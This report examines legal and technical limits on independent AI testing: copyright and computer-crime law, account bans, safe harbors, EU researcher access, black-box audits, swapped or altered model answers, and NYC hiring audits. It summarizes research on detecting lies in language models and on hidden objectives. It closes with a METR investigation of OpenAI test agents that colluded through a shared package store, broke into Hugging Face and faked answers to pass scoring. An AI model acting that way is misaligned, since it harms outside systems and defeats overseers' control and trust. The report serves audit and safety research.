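The Librarian adopted the recommendation in full in October 2024. According to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking*, the Office's general counsel, Suzy Wilson, said at a press briefing that an exemption would not have solved the researchers' problem. Wilson suggested that Congress or other agencies might want to act instead.

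### How much the refusal protects testers

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy treated the reasoning as a partial victory in an analysis co-written by Harley Geiger, who had testified for the Hacking Policy Council. If a company threatens a tester under section 1201 for jailbreaking a chatbot or opening a new account, the tester can now cite the Copyright Office.

The Office's opinion is weaker than an exemption, however, because a court could disagree with it. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a federal agency that the Office has to consult, agreed with the opinion on accounts and rate limits but not on all jailbreaks. Developers often add hidden instructions, called a system prompt, to each conversation and train the model not to reveal them. NTIA thought using a jailbreak to obtain those instructions would be circumvention. A tester who wants to know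 whether a chatbot will write a racist joke therefore seems safer than one who tries to extract its system prompt.

NTIA also gave more weight to the researchers' fears. It pointed out that the penalty for breaking a user agreement may be lower than the one under section 1201, so section 1201 could deter someone willing to risk breaching the contract. The argument is reasonable, and abandoned projects rarely leave a public record. But the supporters could have described a few of them anonymously, which would have answered the Office's main complaint about the evidence.

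As a fallback, NTIA proposed reading the existing security exemption to cover some research on biased or infringing outputs. The Copyright Office refused, partly because that exemption requires the tester to have lawfully acquired the device or to have the system owner's permission. Someone who tests a hosted chatbot against the company's wishes meets neither condition.

Breaking encryption and scraping web pages remain riskier than typing prompts. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, section 1201 probably still prohibits breaking encryption for AI research that isn't about security. Companies are also using anti-circumvention law against scraping. Reddit is suing the scraping company SerpApi and the AI search company Perplexity, and in *Anti-Circumvention Laws Raise the Cost of Knowledge*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Stoltz (2026) argues that the suit also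 threatens researchers and journalists. The Copyright Office's reassurance about prompts would be little help to a group that needs to collect a chatbot's public posts in bulk, as the researchers who counted Grok's images did.

### The 2027 round

The next set of exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030. Petitions were due on August 24, 2026, and the Office published its notice of proposed rulemaking on October 28. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* says that it sorted the requests for new or expanded exemptions into ten classes and set three deadlines for comments:

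- December 7, 2026, for evidence from supporters and neutral parties
- February 22, 2027, for opponents
- March 22, 2027, for replies from supporters and neutral parties

In the investment newsletter article *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One*, Gayed (2026) counts 25 petitions behind the ten classes and describes six of the classes. Those six cover captioning, disc playback, smart televisions, repair and two uses of video games, and none concerns AI research. If AI research is not among the other four, its supporters will have to wait for the next round because the petition deadline has passed. Any exemption they won then would not begin until October 2030.

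The Office intends to recommend renewing the security research exemption. But the exemption requires lawful acquisition or permission, which would still exclude most people who test hosted chatbots.

### Computer-crime law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 poses a more serious threat because it allows both prosecution and private lawsuits. It applies to people who access a computer without authorization or exceed their authorized access. For years, researchers feared that breaking a website's terms of service could count as either.

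In *Sandvig v. Barr*, researchers challenged the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in court. They wanted to create fake profiles on job sites to test for discrimination, much as later researchers used fictitious résumés and teen accounts to test chatbots. The sites' terms banned false information. In March 2020 a federal judge in Washington, D.C., ruled that breaking such terms would not by itself violate the act.

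The Supreme Court narrowed the law further in *Van Buren v. United States* in June 2021. A police officer in Georgia had taken money to look up a licence plate in a police database. The court held that he had not exceeded authorized access, because the law covers whether someone may enter a part of a computer system, not why they do so. By this reasoning, an account holder does not break the law just by using a chatbot to look for bias.

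But the court left open whether a contract can close off part of a system or only a technical barrier can. Testing also becomes riskier after a company expressly withdraws permission. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that a company violated the act when it kept accessing Facebook after receiving a cease-and-desist letter. The Copyright Office thinks that opening a new account after a ban isn't circumvention under section 1201, but its view would not protect a tester from a claim under the act, which is a separate law.

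Federal prosecutors have a policy of not charging good-faith security researchers under the act. It is unclear how far this policy or the section 1201 exemption covers tests for bias, misinformation or copying, and the policy does not stop companies from suing. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy reported in 2024 that the Justice Department was exploring protection for people who disclose AI flaws. Testers who simply prompt a chatbot still fear prosecution, but it has not been happening.

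### Lost accounts

Losing an account is the risk that has most clearly come true. After Reid Southen first reported that Midjourney was reproducing film images, the company banned him. He opened two more accounts to finish the research, and Midjourney banned those too and kept the subscription fees. It also changed its terms to forbid users from trying to violate others' intellectual property rights, and warned that those who did could face a permanent ban or legal action.

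Southen had been looking for infringement by the model, but Midjourney's new terms allowed the company to accuse the tester of trying to infringe copyright. The Copyright Office found no sign that Midjourney had threatened him under section 1201.

Southen finished despite the bans, and the Office saw no evidence that they had imposed a substantial cost. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, a 2024 paper that also discusses the case, says that lost subscriptions quickly add up to hundreds of dollars and that companies may block a tester's email addresses and credit cards. The Office objected that the paper gave no support for these claims. But a ban could do more damage to other kinds of research. A tester comparing the same model over several months needs continuous access, and an academic who uses one account for all their work could lose several projects at once.

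A company can also ban an account without going to court, and often without giving a reason. Testers who download a model's weights don't face this risk, which is one reason independent safety research has concentrated on Meta's open models, according to a study quoted by the U.S. Copyright Office.

### Lawsuits over broken terms

A company can also sue for breach of contract. OpenAI responded to the *New York Times*'s lawsuit by accusing the newspaper of breaking OpenAI's terms. The best-known case against a critic, however, involves a social network.

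X Corp., which runs X, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in July 2023. The group had reported that X was failing to deal with hate speech, and X said the reports had cost it tens of millions of dollars in advertising. X claimed that the group had broken X's terms by scraping posts and had violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act by using someone else's login to a service that analyses posts. X did not sue for defamation, which would have put the truth of the reports at issue.

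Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the case in March 2024. He concluded that X was trying to punish the group for its criticism, and that X could not use a contract claim to recover advertising income it lost because of what the group published. He relied partly on a California law meant to stop lawsuits that punish people for speaking on public issues. X appealed to the Ninth Circuit.

The dismissal is encouraging for testers, but its protection is limited. Many places have no law like California's. The judge also did not rule out enforcing bans on scraping, so a developer that claimed only the cost of serving a tester's automated requests might do better than X did. Even a group that wins must first pay its lawyers. The suit shows that critical research can get a group sued, although this case was about posts on a platform, not the answers of an AI model.

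### The tester's own copies

To find out whether a chatbot has copied a book, a tester needs the book's text to compare with the output. An author testing their own novel already has the text, but a researcher testing 200 novels by other people has to get digital copies of all of them, and most e-books are encrypted.

American academics have an exemption from section 1201 for this kind of work, called text and data mining. It lets researchers at non-profit universities break the encryption on e-books to analyse them by computer. The university must own the copies, or have a licence with no time limit, and must keep them secure. In 2024 the U.S. Copyright Office recommended letting researchers at other non-profit universities use such a collection through a secure login. It would not let the first university send them a copy, because it thought the files could leak once they began circulating.

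This makes it harder for another team to check a result. The second team can log in if its university qualifies and the first team agrees, but otherwise it has to rebuild the collection. A researcher at Temple University told the Office that preparing such a collection costs tens of thousands of dollars on top of the price of the e-books. The Association of Research Libraries (ARL, 2026) reports that the Office intends to recommend renewing the exemption.

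Newspapers, campaign groups and independent researchers don't qualify. They could scan printed books, which have no encryption to break, and argue that making a private copy for comparison is fair use. The Office considered fair use likely for academic text and data mining, but a court might treat a commercial tester differently. Downloading a pirated collection such as Books3 would be riskier, because the judge in *Bartz* refused to excuse Anthropic's downloads from pirate libraries.

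This risk is mostly feared rather than real, because authors and publishers have little reason to sue people whose tests could help them win a case. They might object, though, if a tester published whole chapters of the output.

### Safe harbors

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, asks developers to promise not to sue people for good-faith research (a legal safe harbor) or suspend their accounts for it (what the paper calls a technical safe harbor). In return, researchers would follow the company's disclosure policy, which can also require them to avoid harming users or invading their privacy.

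Testers need a company to promise both not to sue them and not to cut off their access. With only the first promise, a researcher can still lose access halfway through a project. The Copyright Office quoted the paper on this point when explaining why an exemption from section 1201 would not help.

HackerOne published a similar framework in January 2026, the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorized, to refrain from legal action and to waive terms of service that prohibit the research. Authorization matters because the computer-crime law depends on it. But the framework protects testers only from companies that adopt it, and only for tests of those companies' own systems.

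That second limit could leave testers unexpectedly exposed, because many products contain another company's model. HackerOne had raised this problem with the Copyright Office. If a model's developer welcomes testing but a bank that uses the model in its chatbot does not, the developer's promise won't stop the bank from closing a tester's account or suing.

Developers' own safe harbors are mostly narrower. Anthropic's, for example, is part of its security policy, so it offers little to someone checking whether Claude treats job applicants fairly. In 2024 Longpre and colleagues also found that Anthropic and Meta reserved the right to decide whether a tester had acted in good faith. Testers who embarrassed either company would have to rely on it to judge them fairly.

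An AI company's promise not to sue testers cannot exempt them from criminal law, such as the ban on possessing sexual images of children, or stop an author from suing a tester over pirated copies of the author's books.

### Impostors

Developers object that people with bad intentions would pose as researchers. A safety researcher and a criminal may type the same jailbreak, and the company has to decide quickly whether to block them. If it must leave every self-described researcher's account open, it may give the criminal more time. The U.S. Copyright Office had related concerns about exempting research on other people's servers. It said it would have to consider the risk of abuse and the cost of running large numbers of requests, which could make it harder for companies to offer cheap or free services.

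Longpre and colleagues propose two solutions. Universities or other trusted bodies could vet researchers, so that developers would not have to judge each applicant and could not exclude their critics. Companies could also set up an independent appeals process for people who lose their accounts, and be required to explain each suspension. A company could then still suspend a suspected criminal at once, and a genuine researcher could get the account back later.

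Each answer has drawbacks. Vetting by universities suits academics better than it suits a film artist like Southen or a campaign group. It could also spoil some tests, because a developer that knows which accounts belong to researchers could give those accounts better protection than ordinary users get. A vetting body could avoid this by keeping the list secret and naming a researcher only after their account is suspended. Appeals don't have this problem, but they may come too late for someone measuring how a chatbot handles an election.

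The objection also matters much more for some tests than for others. An impostor who gets help with a biological weapon could do enormous harm, so a developer has good reason to insist on vetting before anyone looks for jailbreaks in that field. But an impostor gains almost nothing by submitting 6,000 fictitious résumés or asking a chatbot who the pope is. Developers could protect tests of bias, accuracy and copying without settling the harder question of who should be allowed to attack their most important safeguards.

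### Researcher access under EU law

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines to share data with researchers who study "systemic risks" in the EU, such as threats to elections or to children.

A researcher who wants internal data applies to a national regulator, which checks that they belong to a research organisation, are independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, can keep the data secure and will publish the results free of charge. The company can ask the regulator to change the request if it doesn't have the data, or if sharing it would seriously endanger security or trade secrets. Researchers, including those at non-profit groups, can qualify for access to data already public on the platform without this vetting.

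The second route can override a company's terms of service. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, in part because its terms barred eligible researchers from collecting public data and its procedures unnecessarily obstructed them. By contrast, an American group that scrapes X depends on a judge treating it as Judge Breyer treated the Center for Countering Digital Hate.

Article 40 covers a chatbot only if the Commission has designated the chatbot itself or a service it is part of. Grok is the clearest example, because it posts its answers and images on X. A researcher could use the article to study those posts and perhaps to request internal records about them. ChatGPT is a harder case, because its conversations are private and the act was written for services that spread information to the public or search the web. OpenAI reported in 2025 that ChatGPT's search feature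 had about 120 million monthly users in the EU, well above the act's threshold, but the duty to share data begins only after designation.

Even then, the article would give researchers access to data about risks but no general right to jailbreak a model. A company that shared its records could still suspend the account of someone who attacked its safeguards. Most journalists could not use the article to get internal data unless they worked with a research organisation, and a publisher seeking evidence for a lawsuit would probably fail the commercial independence test.

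## What an API lets a tester see

A tester with a safe harbor and a working account still receives only what the API returns, usually just text. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) measured how far extra queries and computing power can make up for not seeing inside a model. The result depended heavily on the task. Extra queries helped more than inside access in measuring a fairness gap, but no number of them helped to catch a developer who returned false answers.

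### Training probes to do the auditing

Goyal and colleagues used small neural networks, called probes, in place of human auditors. They trained each probe for one audit task and gave it a particular combination of three resources:

- **Access:** the model's output alone, then also its raw scores or word probabilities, then also its hidden layers (the stages of calculation between input and output)
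- **Queries:** how many of the model's answers the probe had to work with
- **Computing power:** the size of the probe, from about 500 to 200,000 adjustable numbers

They ran every combination of query count and access level 64 times with different random choices and compared the probes' accuracy on cases held out of training. If a probe with many queries and little access did as well as one with few queries and full access, an auditor who was refused full access could ask for more queries instead.

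Two of the three tasks use AUROC, the chance that a probe gives a randomly chosen lie a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest answer. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

### Fairness gaps and false answers

For the first task, the researchers built 1,650 small classifiers, programs that sort cases into two classes, and made some much less fair than others. The probe used a classifier's answers to between 4 and 100 queries to estimate the gap between its average predictions for two groups. With a reasonably large probe, more queries cut the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points, while more access cut it by only 1 to 3.

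A fairness gap is a difference between outputs, so an auditor can measure it from outputs alone. As with the résumé tests, the difficulty is collecting enough of them. Bloomberg's reporters probably lost little by not having access to GPT-3.5's internals.

In the second task, a dishonest developer answered the auditor's query about one case with the model's response to a different case, chosen to reverse the decision without looking suspicious. A lender could cheat this way by reporting one applicant's approval as the answer for a similar applicant whom its model had rejected. Probes that received only the decision had an AUROC of 0.50, regardless of their size or number of queries, because a false "yes" is identical to a true one.

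Access to the raw score raised the AUROC by 0.08 on average. Adding the last hidden layer raised it by another 0.06, and adding the first hidden layer by another 0.05. With all three, the average AUROC was about 0.69, which is still unreliable, although that average includes probes that had very few queries.

Outside testers can also catch this kind of cheating by asking the same question from an ordinary account that the developer doesn't connect with the audit, then comparing the answers. But this works only for systems open to the public, and a bank's loan model usually isn't.

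### Detecting lies by language models

The third task used four open-weight language models, with 24 to 72 billion parameters, and a published collection of their conversations. Hidden instructions had told each model either to answer truthfully or to deceive the user about whether a statement was true. A wrong answer counted as a lie only if the model normally got that statement right. The probe received the question and the reply, but not the instructions. The average AUROC was:

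| Access | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | About 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Thirty times as many transcripts therefore made up for most of the missing access. Each further layer added 0.01 or less. These figures are averages, and the results differed widely between models. The reply text alone gave 0.91 for Google's Gemma but only 0.78 for Mistral's model. A regulator that used Gemma to decide how much access auditors need could require too little for Mistral's model.

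The probes did much worse on kinds of lie they had not been trained on. In one kind, the model denied knowing something when the user said they wanted to cause harm. In another, it chose a different answer under that kind of pressure than in neutral conditions. Even with full access and the most transcripts, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On the second kind of lie, the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than guessing.

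All the lies in the training data came from an instruction to deceive, so the probes may have partly learned to detect signs of that instruction. More transcripts usually made probes with access to hidden layers slightly worse at detecting new lies, which fits this explanation. An auditor with full access could therefore report that a model is honest when it is lying in an unfamiliar way.

These results are only a rough guide to real audits. The first two tasks used tiny classifiers with five inputs and artificial data, and an employer's hiring system may behave differently. The fairness figures also come from charts that show the best of the 64 runs, chosen by test score, so an auditor with a single run would probably do worse. But a better-designed probe might achieve more with the same resources.

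### The argument over black-box access

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) make a broader case for access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. A model accepts too many possible inputs to try them all, so black-box testers have to guess which ones matter. They can easily miss a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave. The model's own explanations are unreliable, as the Oversight Board also warned, so they are little help.

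With the weights, a tester can calculate which small changes to a prompt would most increase the chance of a harmful answer, while a black-box tester has to find those changes by trial and error. A tester with the weights can also train the model further to find out whether it still has abilities that its developer tried to suppress.

Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter users by agreeing with their politics. A black-box tester can only try many conversations and look for signs of this. An auditor who examined the model's activations and found no trace of whether the user was conservative or liberal would have stronger evidence that the model does not do this. The lie-detection results are a reason for caution, however, because a probe may find no trace simply because it tests for the wrong thing.

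Outsiders can get some of these benefits without access to a commercial model's weights. Casper and colleagues mention that researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by working on open-weight models and then trying the attacks on the commercial ones.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, which Cen co-wrote two years before the study with Goyal and Ho, argues that an informative audit needs at least black-box access. Such access works for any type of model, lets the auditor try new situations instead of relying on past records, and carries less risk than deeper access. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' position, since black-box access can be necessary without being sufficient. But the paper also says that black-box results are guaranteed to reflect how the system behaves in practice. This claim is too strong, because a developer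 can run a different system for its customers or treat the auditor's queries differently.

An experiment from 2025 supports the case for deeper access. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues had teams investigate a model trained to pursue a hidden objective. According to Goyal and colleagues, a team with the model's weights and training data discovered the objective, and the team limited to an API did not. Because the successful team had both the weights and the data, the comparison can't show which mattered more. One team's failure also doesn't prove that the objective was impossible to find through the API. Goyal and colleagues cite another study in which lie detectors with internal access did only slightly better than those without it.

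Developers worry that auditors with access could leak a model or its trade secrets. While lobbying over the EU AI Act in 2021, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than direct access to its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated and suggest ways to limit leaks. A special API could let auditors analyze the model without copying its weights, or auditors could work in a secure room at the company under a confidentiality agreement. OpenAI's "sandbox" for the news publishers was such a room, although it held training data rather than a model.

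### Hidden probabilities, slow queries and withdrawn models

Some APIs used to give testers a limited view inside the model by returning the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, lists which models still do:

| Model | Release | Probabilities returned for each token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 | 2024–2025 | Up to 20 |
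| GPT-5 | August 2025 | None |
| GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 | 2025–2026 | Up to 5, in some configurations |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | Up to 20 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro and 3.1 Pro | 2025–2026 | None |
| All Claude models | – | None |

Developers have a legitimate reason to hide a model's log probabilities. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) explains that researchers have used them to work out trade secrets such as the width of a model's internal layers. The paper also uses them to detect unannounced changes to a model.

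Suppose an update lowers a model's chance of answering "yes" to a question from 70% to 65%. A tester who can see the probability could notice this after a few requests. A tester who sees only text would need about 1,400 answers from before the update and another 1,400 from after it, according to the formula from the résumé tests.

Companies also limit how fast a tester can work. When a Stanford team tested chatbots through their websites, it sent at most 150 queries every three hours to stay within the companies' limits and avoid looking like a bot. At that pace, 3,000 queries take two and a half days. Showing that a fault occurs less than once in a million uses requires three million queries, which would take almost seven years. APIs are faster, but the tester pays for every answer.

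A model may also disappear before anyone can repeat the test. In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, Sarkar (2026) asked eight open-weight models to identify the parts of a prompt, such as its rules and conditions. The models often gave different results for identical requests. Within ten weeks, the company hosting them had withdrawn four of the eight, so nobody can rerun the study as designed. Another tester could still look for copies of those models elsewhere, but would not have that option if OpenAI or Anthropic withdrew a model.

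### Differences between the API and the chatbot

*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, Stanford, 2026) tested whether API results apply to the products that most people use. The researchers sent the same questions from nine standard tests to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, through both the API and the website. They turned off memory and, where possible, web search, opened a new chat for each question and submitted both copies within seconds of each other.

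The API versions scored 3.4 percentage points higher on average. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the gap was 4.6 points, about as large as the average difference between GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 when the team tested both through the API.

Some individual gaps were much larger. In one test, the researchers showed the model a person's account of a moral conflict and then a version with the roles reversed, to see whether it would side with the writer both times. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28 points worse on the website than through the API, meaning it flattered website users far more often. The ranking of models could also change. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored higher than GPT-5.3 Instant on a social bias test through the API (92.8% to 91.5%) but lower on the website (90.8% to 93.9%).

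The team also tried adding publicly circulated versions of the chatbots' system prompts to the API requests. For the five models tested this way, the average gap in either direction barely changed, from 6.5 to 6.4 points. Adjusting the models' randomness and reasoning settings didn't reliably close it either. The researchers could not confirm that the website and the API used exactly the same model, and a mismatch might explain some of the difference. A formal auditor could check this in the company's records.

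For safety behaviour, the difference can be much greater. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports that GPT-4o referred users to help 40 times as often in ChatGPT as through the API. A campaign group that tested only the API would have badly underestimated how often ChatGPT did this. Nor could the group have assumed that ChatGPT is always safer, because GPT-5 showed more harmful behaviour there than through the API.

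A chatbot's API and consumer version can also use different sources. When researchers asked Gemini for product recommendations in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), the API cited 661 different websites and the consumer version cited 376. A publisher that used the API to check how often Gemini cites its articles to consumers could get the wrong answer.

Testing the website directly avoids these problems, but the terms of service may forbid the automated browsing that Wang and colleagues used.

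### Swapped models

Many companies sell access to the same open-weight models. A dishonest seller could save money by advertising a large model but running a smaller one, or a compressed version that stores the weights less precisely. A tester might then publish findings about the advertised model based on answers from the substitute.

In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) simulated swapping a model for a compressed version and tried to detect the change. They trained software to tell the two apart using 10,000 examples of text from each, and it was right about half the time, no better than guessing. Similar software can tell different companies' models apart about 98% of the time.

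Asking the model what it is didn't work either. At best, the models gave their family name and developer, and a hidden instruction could often make them identify as something else. The researchers also compared the answers statistically with those from a trusted copy. For the smaller models, this test usually detected the compressed version only about 5% of the time, the same rate at which it would falsely flag an honest company.

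A company could make detection harder still by using another model for only some answers, or by using the advertised model whenever it recognised a question from a published test. *API-TAIL* (2026), by the company TokenRhythm Technologies, partly solves this by looking for answers that the advertised model would be very unlikely to write. A partial swap produces a few of these, whereas differences in the settings honest companies choose tend to affect all the answers. The method detected small shares of swapped answers in artificial mixtures.

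Testers can compare an open-weight model with a copy they run themselves, but they can't do that with GPT or Claude. Cai and colleagues suggest using secure hardware that can prove which model produced an answer. But the company selling the service would have to install it, and a cheating company would have little reason to.

### Altered answers

A company that recognises an auditor's queries can also change the answers. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) calculates the minimum number it would have to change to hide an unfair gap between two groups:

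altered answers = (true gap − gap the auditor tolerates) × size of the smaller group

Suppose an auditor submits 1,000 fictitious job applicants, 500 from each group, and accepts a gap of up to 2 percentage points between the groups. If the true gap is 10 points, the company can pass by changing 40 answers (0.08 × 500).

The auditor can defend against this by including some queries whose honest answers they already know. If the auditor always notices when the company has altered one of these, and the company can't tell which they are, the chance of catching it with *k* such queries is:

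1 − (1 − altered answers ÷ all answers)^*k*

If a company altered 40 of 1,000 answers, an auditor who already knew the model's real answers to ten of the questions would catch it about 34% of the time, and one who knew 50 would catch it 87% of the time. The auditor could collect the real answers beforehand through ordinary accounts. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) describes a related method, in which the auditor checks the answers against private expectations of how the model should behave. This method becomes much weaker if the company learns what those expectations are.

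Companies can also cheat by choosing which records an auditor sees. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) shows that a company can pick a sample that looks representative and fair even when the full set is unfair. It recommends that auditors choose the sample themselves and make it as large as possible. *Fairness Auditing* (2026) finds that even after an honest audit, a company can change how its model treats the cases the auditor didn't check, unless the auditor checked nearly every case that matters.

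These papers show what a dishonest company could do, not that any AI developer has done it. The danger is greater for a formal auditor, because the company knows who the auditor is and when the audit will happen. A journalist with an ordinary account is harder to recognise and can repeat the test months after the formal audit ends.

### Researcher access programs

OpenAI and Anthropic give researchers free API credits. OpenAI offers up to $1,000 in credits, which expire after 12 months, and reviews applications every three months. Its areas of interest include fairness, misuse and the social effects of AI. According to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, applicants must belong to a university or other research organisation, or to a non-profit that does research. A researcher who moves to another university has to apply again and can't transfer the credits.

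A thousand dollars would pay for about eight runs like the one that extracted the first Harry Potter novel from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It would be more than enough for many bias tests, but Cooper estimates that Liu and colleagues spent more than ten times that generating text from GPT-4o.

Anthropic's program is for research on AI safety and alignment, or making AI systems act as people intend. Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* says the company receives thousands of applications a month and evaluates them on the first Monday.

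OpenAI's credits work only for its public models, and Anthropic says it can't give participants access to non-public or experimental models. So researchers in both programs get the same view of the model as a paying customer.

They don't get much protection either. OpenAI's participants must follow its usage policies, and those who lose their accounts over safety research can appeal through the help center. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* lets the company slow down, suspend or close an account it only suspects of breaking the rules. Anthropic runs separate verification programs that adjust its safeguards for approved users in fields such as cybersecurity, but researchers have to apply for those too.

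Applicants also have to tell the developer who they are and what they plan to study, which makes their queries easier to recognise. A tester worried that the developer might alter the answers could repeat part of the study from an ordinary paid account and compare the results. Novelists and commercial newspapers don't qualify for OpenAI's credits, but they can buy the same access.

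## How well formal audits perform

A formal auditor should be able to see records that no API returns, such as a company's hiring figures or the internal reasoning of its AI agents. In practice, auditors have had to work with incomplete data, tight deadlines and terms set by the company they were auditing.

### New York's hiring audits

In July 2023, New York City became the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to *Null Compliance* (2024). Its Local Law 144 requires employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to have the tools independently audited every year, publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tools.

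The auditor compares how the tool treats each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor calculates the share of each group it selected. For a tool that scores them, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scored above the median for the whole sample. The law then requires this ratio for each group:

impact ratio = the group's rate ÷ the rate of the most successful group

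*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The women's ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8, exactly at the threshold of the four-fifths rule. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and comply with the law, although other discrimination laws would still apply.

These audits can use the results of real applicants, which Bloomberg's reporters could not get for their résumé test. But in 83% of the audits Gerchick and colleagues collected, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Suppose 50 more people applied in the example above without stating their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 40 out of 150 and their ratio 0.53. If the tool selected all 50 women instead, the ratio would be 1.2.

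Gerchick and colleagues repeated this calculation for every audit that disclosed how many people were missing, and found that in the worst case 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. The figure fell to 28% when they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others.

An employer can also publish an audit that includes few or none of its own decisions, because the law lets auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool. If there is too little real data, the auditor can use test data instead, as happened in 16% of the reports. At least one audit used randomly generated scores, which can't show how the tool treats applicants.

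### Employers that decide the law doesn't apply

Few employers have published an audit. For *Null Compliance*, 155 students checked 391 employers about five months after the law took effect and found audits from 18 and notices to applicants from 13. Gerchick and colleagues kept searching until November 2024 and found 44 reports covering 116 audits. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had one, while an industry report found that more than 98% use software to track applicants. Not all of that software falls under the law, so the gap doesn't measure how many companies are breaking it.

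The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other factors, such as a manager's decision. An employer that gives a software score 45% of the weight and the interview 40% needs an audit, but an employer that uses the same software and swaps those weights doesn't. Each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its use of the tool, and applicants can't see the weights.

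Someone who finds no audit on a company's website can't tell whether the company is breaking the law, has no tool to audit, or has decided that its tool is exempt. *Null Compliance* takes its title from this uncertainty.

The same discretion affects which results become public. An employer that gets a bad result can withhold it, or give the tool less weight and claim that the law no longer applies. The fine for one continuing violation is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, but publishing evidence of discrimination could lead to a much more expensive lawsuit.

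In the 13 published audit reports collected for *Null Compliance*, 96% of the impact ratios were above 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues later found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of their audits. These findings are compatible because the 13 reports had about 30 ratios each. If each ratio had an independent 4% chance of being low, about 71% of such reports would contain at least one low ratio (1 − 0.96^30 ≈ 0.71). Some low ratios will also be due to chance, especially for small groups. Neither figure covers tools whose audits were never published.

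### The city's enforcement

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relies mainly on complaints to enforce the city's AI hiring law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called this system "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). When the comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, 75% never reached the department.

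The department reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The comptroller found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has since gained money and staff and become more aggressive in general. That could lead to cases under Local Law 144, but Gerchick and colleagues knew of none when they published in 2025.

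These audits were useful largely because outsiders collected them. The city kept no public collection, so Gerchick of the American Civil Liberties Union and five colleagues spent hundreds of hours finding and copying the audits. Some employers had replaced the first year's audit with the second year's at the same web address, so nobody could have compared the two without the researchers' copies.

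### METR's investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and datasets. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated with OpenAI's permission and reported its findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The investigation was close to a formal audit, with an agreed scope and deep access, but it had no criteria for passing and OpenAI had no legal duty to respond.

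Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. They had agreed on seven questions with the company:

- Which models took part, and were they meant for release?
- What instructions did the agents have?
- What did they do, and in what order?
- What was their reasoning?
- Did they try to hide what they were doing?
- Did they work together?
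- Did the test itself contribute to their behaviour?

OpenAI asked for the last question. The agreement excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how training had produced the behaviour, whether OpenAI's planned fixes were adequate, and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that the investigators could not query. OpenAI said it had deactivated the model and that its own researchers could not use it either.

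METR still established that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a shared store of software packages, and that around 700 of them joined the attack. Hugging Face could detect intruders on its own systems, but OpenAI held the agents' written reasoning. The investigators received about 1,300 transcripts of that reasoning.

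The transcripts suggested that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, a motive that would have been hard to guess from the attack. OpenAI had told them to break into test programs by exploiting a particular flaw in each one, but some of these tasks were impossible. The agents soon worked out how to fake the required answer, though they believed a checker would read their transcripts and disqualify them. OpenAI was not running such a checker, and the fake answers would have passed.

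No outsider could have found this out. The main model had never been released, so testers could not even have sent it a prompt.

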